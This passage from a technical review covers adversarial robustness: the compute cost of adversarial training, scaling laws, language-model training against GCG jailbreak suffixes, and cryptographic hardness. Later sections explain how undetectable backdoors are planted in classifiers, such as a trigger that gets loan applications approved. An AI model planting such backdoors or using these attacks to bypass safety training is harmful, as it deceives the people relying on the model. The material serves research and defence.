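The single-step attack therefore reduces compute by a factor of less than three. The other improvements also speed up ordinary training, so they reduce the defender's total compute without changing the ratio between robust and ordinary training. Still, 1.5 million passes equal only 1,500 attacks of 1,000 passes each, which is much better for the defender than 80,000.

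Wong and colleagues describe single-step training as just as effective as PGD training, but in their results PGD training reached higher robust accuracy when it ran for longer. Seven-step PGD training reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, while the best single-step network reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. The robustness from single-step training appears to be real. On small MNIST networks, an exact solver proved that 96.8% of images were safe at a perturbation budget of 0.1 after single-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

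### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also fail completely. In this failure, which Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting, the network's accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero partway through training, even on the training images. The network still resists the single-step attack it is training on, so the failure is hard to detect from the training loss.

Small changes to the attack used in training determine whether the network ends up robust. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the final network had 46.06% robust accuracy. With a step of 16/255, it had 0.00%. Starting from the clean image also gave 0.00%. Both failed networks classified more than 85% of clean images correctly, so a defender who tested only on clean images or with FGSM could have thought they were robust.

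Wong and colleagues attribute the failed runs to their narrow range of perturbations. A full-sized step from the clean image changes each coordinate by +ε, −ε or 0. A step of 2ε from a random point also pushes coordinates to the edge of the budget. The network never trains on the values in between and may remain vulnerable there.

This account also fits the strong curvature that Qin and colleagues measured in networks trained with only one or two attack steps. A network can lower its loss on FGSM examples either by becoming robust or by curving the loss surface so sharply that the FGSM step points in the wrong direction.

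*Fast Is Better Than Free* addresses failures in single-step adversarial training by running PGD on a small batch of training images during training and stopping when accuracy against PGD collapses. With this change, the two settings that had failed reached robust accuracies of 38.86% and 40.38%, but clean accuracy was only about 71% because training ended so early. A defender who trains against a single-step attack therefore still needs a multi-step attack to check the result.

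### Weak returns to compute

If training took less compute, the defender could use larger networks and more data. To measure how much this helps, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks for *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), using more than ten thousand GPU hours. They varied the network's size from 36 to 266 million parameters, the number of attack steps from one to ten, the loss, the activation function and the length of training. Some runs also used a million synthetic images from a generative model.

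They grouped the runs by training compute, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each group and fitted

accuracy = C × (FLOPs)^α.

The exponent α was 0.01, so doubling the compute multiplies accuracy by 2^0.01, which raises 60% to 60.4%. Increasing the compute a hundredfold raises it to about 63%. Reaching 70% would take about five million times as much compute, but this estimate could be wrong by several orders of magnitude in either direction because α has only one significant figure.

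The curve describes a particular set of training methods. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.14%, below the published record of 71%. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier network with a reported accuracy of 63.58% but got 59.92%, despite carefully checking their code and settings. Their results have no confidence intervals and come from one small dataset. Robustness improved faster with compute in the runs that used synthetic data, which suggests that data had been a bottleneck.

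### The estimate of 10^30 FLOPs

Bartoldson and colleagues included the quality of the synthetic images in their scaling law. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 300 million images from several generators. For synthetic images as good as real ones, their fitted formula is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but the 0.48 remains however much the defender spends. A second formula converts the loss to accuracy under 40-step PGD:

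accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

Substituting a loss of 0.48 gives an accuracy ceiling of 90%. With the best division of compute between parameters and images, the two formulas predict 78% accuracy for 10^21 FLOPs, 86% for 10^25 and 89% for 10^30.

The scaling law indicated that earlier record-holders had trained networks that were too large on too few images. A network less than a third the size of the previous best, trained with the same amount of compute, did one percentage point better. A smaller network also takes less computation to classify each image, but attacking it takes proportionately less computation too.

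The largest network set a record in 2024, but it classified only 73.71% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack. It trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. At 27 forward passes per image, its training took as much computation as 6.75 million attacks of 1,000 steps each.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 FLOPs, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards available at the time. Their record network used hundreds of millions of times less compute. The estimate depends heavily on the target accuracy, because accuracy barely rises with added compute near its ceiling. By the same formulas, 88% accuracy would take about 10^28 FLOPs and 87% about 3 × 10^26.

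The figure for human performance is also rough. Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the record network had got wrong. Their average accuracy on the full test set was 90.46%, assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly. But the attack targeted the network, so this figure doesn't measure how robust human vision is to an attack designed against it.

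Many of the human errors may have been due to the images themselves. The researchers judged that 727 of the attacked images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed a different one. Without those images, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%. A budget of 8/255 can therefore change what a small picture shows, and training should not make a network give the original label in those cases.

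### Attack and defence compute in language models

The CIFAR-10 studies increased the defender's compute but kept the evaluation attack fixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) increased compute for both attacker and defender. It mostly studied language models converted into binary classifiers, which make it easy to tell whether an attack has worked. The models came from two open families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion).

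The six classification tasks were:

- recognising spam emails
- judging whether a film review is positive
- picking the more helpful of two conversations
- picking the more harmless of two conversations
- checking whether two passwords match
- comparing the lengths of two words.

A seventh task tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests.

The main attack was GCG, which added ten tokens to each input. The other two attacks were BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time without gradients, and random suffixes. Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were often, but not always, more robust. On the spam task, GCG succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

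Adversarial training began with a classifier that had already learned its task and proceeded in rounds:

1. Attack 200 training examples with GCG and add the results to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and the clean data, with at most 800 from the pool. In later rounds, favour attacked examples that are recent or have a high loss.
3. Train on these 1,000 examples and save the model.

The attack grew from 8 to 64 GCG steps over the run because the models soon resisted the weaker version. Finding the attacked examples takes most of the compute. If each of the 128 candidates in a GCG step needs a full forward pass, attacking 200 examples takes between 70 and 560 times as much computation as training on the 1,000 training examples. Reusing old examples from the pool keeps the total from being higher.

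On several tasks, adversarial training against GCG reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more FLOPs to reach the same robustness.

Howe and colleagues then calculated how much compute an attacker needs per input for a 2% success rate, and plotted it against the defender's training compute on logarithmic axes. If the line has slope s, doubling the defender's compute multiplies the attacker's requirement by 2^s. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the attacker's requirement. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who used 1,024 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only 32 times as much.

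The lines for larger models lay further towards the defender's side of the plot. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it. This extrapolates beyond every model they tested, and it compares one training run with an attack on one input. A 2% success rate is also a low threshold, useful mainly to an attacker who can try many inputs.

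Adversarial training was less effective when the attack differed from the one used in training. Models trained against GCG suffixes did resist BEAST, a weaker attack. When GCG instead inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their robustness, but some smaller ones stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the start of the text.

Howe and colleagues suggest that a less expensive training attack, such as one that perturbs the model's internal values directly, might improve the slopes.

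### How the defender's bill grows with model size

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used data released by Howe and colleagues to measure how defence compute grows with model size. Canale registered the method, analysis code and decision rule before examining the outcomes, which left less room to choose an analysis because it gave a striking answer. However, Howe and colleagues had already plotted the same runs, so the general trends were public.

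The main analysis covers the spam task and eight sizes of Pythia, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs for each. It measures the total compute a defender needs, including the search for adversarial examples, to reduce the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack to 10%. The success rate had to stay that low at the next saved model, and accuracy on clean text had to stay within two percentage points of its starting value.

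The compute needed for defence grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore took about four times as much compute to defend. Compute for pretraining, the initial training on general text, grew in proportion to N because all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text. Defence compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

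The result fits the shift in advantage towards the defender that Howe and colleagues saw in larger models. A 128-step attack on a model ten times as large takes about ten times as much compute, while the defence against it takes only four times as much. But the larger model also takes ten times as much compute to pretrain and run, so enlarging a model only to make attacks harder would greatly increase the defender's total compute.

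In the reanalysis, the exponent stayed below 1 on the other three tasks: 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word lengths. The word-length estimate was too uncertain for a verdict under the registered rule. Changing the target to 5% gave an exponent of 0.58, and changing it to 20% gave 0.47.

The largest doubt is about the training recipe, which varied with model size. Howe and colleagues used up to 60 rounds for the smallest models and as few as five for the largest, and the training attack strengthened more slowly in the longer runs. Canale notes that this probably inflated the compute figures for small models and so made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to resolve this doubt. Compute also appeared to rise more steeply among larger models, but the evidence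 fell just short of statistical significance.

This is one author's analysis of small classifiers, and it doesn't establish how adversarial training scales for chat models that give open-ended answers. The exponent also depends on the attack used in training. Training against random suffixes, which need no gradients and far less computation per attempt, didn't reduce GCG's success rate to 10% at any model size.

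## Comparison with cryptographic hardness

In experiments by Howe and colleagues, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute an attacker needed. With a cipher, adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work. Moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key in AES, the standard cipher, multiplies the work of a brute-force search by 2^128 but raises the user's own computation by about 40%.

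### Why wrong guesses do not help a codebreaker

A long key gives little protection if wrong guesses reveal how close they are. Suppose a lock has a 128-bit key and displays the number of correct bits after each guess. An attacker can flip one bit at a time, keep each flip that raises the number, and find the key in at most 129 guesses. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong bit gives output that looks as random as the output from a key with 60 wrong bits, so the attacker may need up to 2^128 guesses.

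An attacker can use a network's loss to tell whether a change to the input brings the attack closer to success. The loss usually changes a little when the input changes a little, and one backward pass computes how small changes in each input coordinate affect it.

A white-box attacker also has everything the defender has, whereas a codebreaker lacks the key. But hardness doesn't always require a secret. A cryptographic hash function reduces any file to a short string without using a key, yet nobody has found two files with the same output under the widely used SHA-256. With both ciphers and hash functions, an attacker can't tell a near miss from any other failure.

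Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, relate this difference to arithmetic. One well-known hash function multiplies its input by a matrix, as a network layer does, but keeps only the remainders after division by a fixed number. Remainders wrap around, so two similar inputs can have completely different outputs. A network uses ordinary arithmetic and maps nearby inputs to nearby outputs, which is why its internal representations are useful for comparing data. Bogdanov and colleagues add that cryptographic designs are rigid, in that small changes can destroy their security, and that models trained on noisy data cannot easily express the operations these designs use.

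### Does trainability force useful input gradients?

One argument is that a network that gradient descent can train should also be easy to attack with gradient descent. Training works only if the weight gradients are informative, and the same backward pass computes the input gradient.

For a fully connected first layer, part of this is provable. The layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W. Let u be the gradient of the loss with respect to the result. The weight gradient is the table of products u_i·x_j, whose length is ‖u‖‖x‖, and the input gradient is Wᵀu. If σ is the smallest factor by which Wᵀ can stretch a vector, then

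length of input gradient ≥ σ · (length of weight gradient)/‖x‖.

When σ is above zero, any example that can still change the first layer's weights has a nonzero input gradient. A layer with more units than inputs has σ = 0, so its input gradient is not guaranteed to be nonzero, though it usually is.

A nonzero gradient may still poorly predict the loss a short distance away. Networks that suffer catastrophic overfitting train without difficulty, yet their input gradients mislead single-step attacks. The inequality also doesn't cover steps before the first trained layer. For example, rounding the input leaves the weight gradients intact but makes the input gradient zero, so the attacker needs a differentiable substitute for the rounding step.

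An attacker would have no obvious way to approximate a cryptographic hash placed in front of the network. But the hash would also give two nearly identical photographs unrelated codes, so the network could memorise its training images and learn nothing about new ones. The obstacle to this defence therefore seems to be generalisation more than trainability, because generalisation relies on similar inputs having similar representations.

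Conversely, a network can have usable input gradients even when its weight gradients are all zero. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that any network can be converted into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function but has zero weight gradients for every loss. The conversion adds enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect, so gradient descent can't alter the new network. The outputs are the same as before, so the input gradients are also the same wherever they exist, and an attacker can use them as easily as on the original.

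### Hard puzzles and typical networks

Katz and colleagues' 2017 proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete seems to offer the defender some hope. The proof encodes 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, as a network. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can check this clause by computing

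1 − ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 0 if A and B are false and C is true, and 1 otherwise. Adding up the results for all the clauses gives the number that hold. Asking whether any input can push the output up to the total number of clauses is then the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution. Setting every input to one half would also satisfy every clause, so the proof needs extra units that force the inputs close to 0 or 1.

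A method that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore solve every such puzzle. But the weights of these networks encode a puzzle, and there is no evidence that training on photographs produces weights like them. The theorems on single gradient steps show that typical networks with random weights are easy to attack.

Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, because a user picks her key at random and can't check whether she has drawn an easy one. Lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a grid with many dimensions, are popular partly because researchers have proved that a method that solved typical instances of certain randomly generated problems would also solve the worst instances of a lattice problem. No comparable result connects the hardest ReLU networks to the ones people train.

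Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) prove in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that any defense relying on the attacker's limited computation requires average-case hardness. Suppose attackers with unlimited computation succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones against some classifier, and a program can efficiently generate new examples. Then a program can also efficiently generate logic formulas that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. This follows because the statement "some perturbation within the budget fools this classifier" can be written as a logic formula whose variables are the bits of the perturbation.

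An unconditional proof that such a defence works would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Defenders would have to rely on unproved assumptions, as cryptographers do.

### Classifiers protected by signatures

Garg and colleagues also use digital signatures to construct learning problems in which hardness does protect the classifier. The holder of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging one without the private key is computationally infeasible.

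The construction starts from any classifier that has adversarial examples and changes the data it receives:

1. Generate a new pair of keys for each image and sign the image with the private key.
2. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that a reader can recover it even if a fixed share of its bits are wrong.
3. Attach the signature and the encoded key to the image.
4. Have the classifier check the signature first, and reject the input without giving a label if the check fails.

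The budget limits how many bits the attacker may change. If she changes the image, she needs a new signature, which she can't forge. If she substitutes her own public key, the error-correcting code restores the original unless she exceeds the budget. An attacker with unlimited computation can perturb the image as before and find a valid signature by exhaustive search. Signatures can be short, so replacing one changes few additional bits.

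A second construction always gives a label, so it suits systems such as traffic-sign readers that can't refuse to answer. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, but attackers with unlimited computing power make it wrong about half the time. It works only for a specially designed problem and can't be added to an existing classifier.

Photographs don't come with signatures, and adding them would not help much under these rules. The classifier accepts any public key, so a spammer could perturb her own picture, generate new keys and sign the result. The rules forbid this only because replacing the encoded key changes more bits than the budget allows. In practice, the budget is meant to keep changes to the picture too small for a person to notice, and nobody looks at the key. A camera maker could sign photographs with its own key, but that would establish where a picture came from without helping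 the classifier recognize what it shows, and someone could still put a sticker on a traffic sign before the camera takes its picture.

Garg and colleagues present their result as proof that hardness can help in principle, but leave open whether it can help in natural tasks such as image classification.

### Where efficient attacks always exist

For some kinds of data, no classifier design can make attacks computationally hard. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) study inputs with n statistically independent coordinates and measure an attack by how many coordinates it changes. They show that if a classifier already misclassifies a constant share of ordinary inputs, an efficient attack can make it misclassify almost any input by changing on the order of √n coordinates.

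A simple case shows why on the order of √n changes are enough. Suppose the input is 10,000 fair coin flips and the classifier errs whenever at least 5,083 are heads, which happens about 5% of the time. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so 99% of inputs are within about 200 changes of an error. Earlier proofs that adversarial examples exist rely on the same concentration of measure. In general, the errors can form any pattern, and the attacker needs a way to find them.

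The attack goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it estimates the probability of an error by filling in the remaining coordinates at random many times. If some value would raise this probability by at least about 1/√n, the attack chooses that value. Otherwise, it keeps the original value, unless that would lower the probability, in which case it picks a value that doesn't. The attack needs no gradients, so hiding them would not stop it.

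To raise the error rate from μ to ρ, the attack changes on average at most

(2/μ) · √(n · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

coordinates. With an initial error rate of 5% and a target of 99%, this is about 35,700 of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 image, or 24%. For a CIFAR-10 image it exceeds the total number of coordinates, so it says nothing.

The assumption of independent coordinates also fits real images poorly. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, and a picture with independent pixels looks like noise. The attack may change each chosen coordinate by any amount, and it needs access to the true label of any input it tests. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) improves the bounds and extends efficient attacks to other distance measures, such as the sum of absolute changes for normally distributed inputs.

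These results don't contradict the signature construction, because a signature depends on the image it signs, so the coordinates are not independent. Natural images don't satisfy the conditions of either theorem, so neither theorem shows whether an efficient attack must exist for them.

### Weaknesses that only a key holder can find

Goldwasser and colleagues use the same tools to help a dishonest party. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications, and the company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few details without the bank noticing.

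In the first construction, the company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits of the loan amount, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's decision. Without the private key, no efficient search can find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, and seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help. Someone who reads the network's code may still notice the check. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a network of depth four can run the check for some lattice-based signatures, so it would add little to a large model.

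The second construction hides the weakness even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, where the first-layer weights are random and only the output weights are trained. The company draws the random weights from a distribution that looks normal but has a secret direction. Adding a vector along this direction to any input flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the classifier's decision. Detecting the altered weights is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems. However, anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find the added vector and use it on other inputs.

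If the original classifier had no adversarial examples, the signature construction would give it one for every input, and only the key holder could find them. Defenders would like this cryptographic hardness, but they gain nothing from it here, because the original classifier had no adversarial examples for an attacker to find. If the original classifier already has ordinary adversarial examples, the backdoor does not make them harder to find. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the lattice-based backdoor.

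The second construction also limits what testing can achieve. Suppose a training method produces only robust classifiers when run honestly, but also allows an undetectable backdoor that gives every input an adversarial example. An efficient test that could confirm robustness from the weights would pass the honest classifiers and fail the backdoored ones. It would therefore tell the two apart, which contradicts the assumption that no efficient algorithm can.

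*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies the approach to modern image networks. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the hidden trigger made the network classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, compared with 33% for an unaltered network. Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%, a difference that a buyer might notice if they had an unaltered model for comparison.

Bogdanov and colleagues come closest to finding cryptographic hardness in an ordinary network component. Their networks start with a fixed random layer that has far fewer outputs than inputs, and the later layers train as usual, within limits on how much they can stretch or shrink distances. The hard problem is to find two different inputs, made up of whole numbers such as pixel values, that the network maps to almost the same output. If inputs could take any real value, linear algebra would find such pairs quickly,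 because a layer with fewer outputs than inputs maps some different inputs to the same output, but rounding those inputs to whole numbers pushes their outputs too far apart.

The trainer can first choose a vector z of +1s and −1s, then draw the random layer so that it maps z almost to zero. Adding z to any input then barely changes the output. In tests on single layers with 100 inputs and 30 outputs, the planted vector produced an output of length 3.3 × 10^−10, while the vector found by the best of three search algorithms produced one of length 0.13.

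The researchers also trained such a network on Fashion-MNIST, and a linear classifier using its output reached about 89% accuracy. So a network can learn from real images while a search problem over its inputs stays hard, at least in theory. But the theorem guarantees very little for this network, which has 784 inputs and 256 first-layer outputs. The trainer's guaranteed advantage must exceed 1 to be meaningful, and here it is proportional to 2^(784/256)/√(784 × 256), or about 0.02, before allowing for distortion in later layers.

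The hardness also doesn't cover the attacks that matter to most defenders. An ordinary adversarial example changes an input slightly to get a different output, but the theorem is about the difficulty of finding different inputs with similar outputs. Random matrix theory gives a σ of about 12 for a first layer of this size with standard normal weights, so the layer passes a strong gradient back to the input, and the theorem doesn't prevent FGSM from using it.

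### Hardness on the defender's side

Computational hardness can also prevent a defender from finding a robust classifier. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) construct tasks for which robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently. This result assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. In other tasks they construct, the difficulty is finding a robust classifier. They call this "win-win" because a failure to learn robust classifiers efficiently would yield new cryptographic tools.

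*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) proves that robust learning can be computationally hard, assuming only that some ordinary learning problem is hard. It also shows that a defender can fail for lack of data, however much computing power she has. For example, a rule might answer yes only if 40 particular bits of the input are all 1. In a million random examples, the answer will almost certainly be no every time, so the learner can't tell which 40 bits matter. But a typical input already has about 20 of them set to 1, and an attacker who may flip 20 bits can reach inputs where the right answer is yes. The paper proves that no learner can robustly learn rules of this kind from a reasonable number of random examples once the attacker may flip somewhat more than log n of the n bits.

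Like the signature construction, these tasks are artificial. They show that hardness, if it appears in a natural problem, may obstruct the defender as well as the attacker.

### Making attacks unprofitable

A defender may not need exponential hardness. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow from computer security the idea of a work factor, the effort an attacker must spend to break a system. They argue that defenders should aim to raise the minimum effort an attack requires until it deters realistic attackers, because a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the effort.

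In their experiments, GCG cost at most about five cents per harmful request, assuming a graphics card rents for $1 an hour. Raising that to $100 would require a 2,000-fold increase in the compute the attack needs. Adding 11 bits to a cipher's key increases the work of a brute-force attack by slightly more than that, a factor of 2,048. If the attacker's compute grew only as the square root of the defender's, the defender would need four million times as much training compute to achieve the 2,000-fold increase.

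The defender also has to increase the computation needed for every attack that works, because increasing it for GCG alone achieves nothing while fixed templates need less. Averages across categories of harm can also hide weak spots. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the computation needed to break a single model varied by up to about five times between categories, and that extra safety training left some categories much easier to break than others.

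A constant-factor advantage can disappear when someone improves the attack, as Li, Guo and colleagues did with GCG, or when attackers share the computation by reusing a perturbation or suffix.

Deterrence is more plausible when each success is worth little. At the same assumed price, the attack that took 1.5 card-hours per image against a purifier would cost $1.50 per image, which would ruin a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message. A service can also deter attackers by means other than computation, such as closing accounts after repeated suspicious requests. This doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the attacker can run it on her own machine and make as many attempts as she likes.
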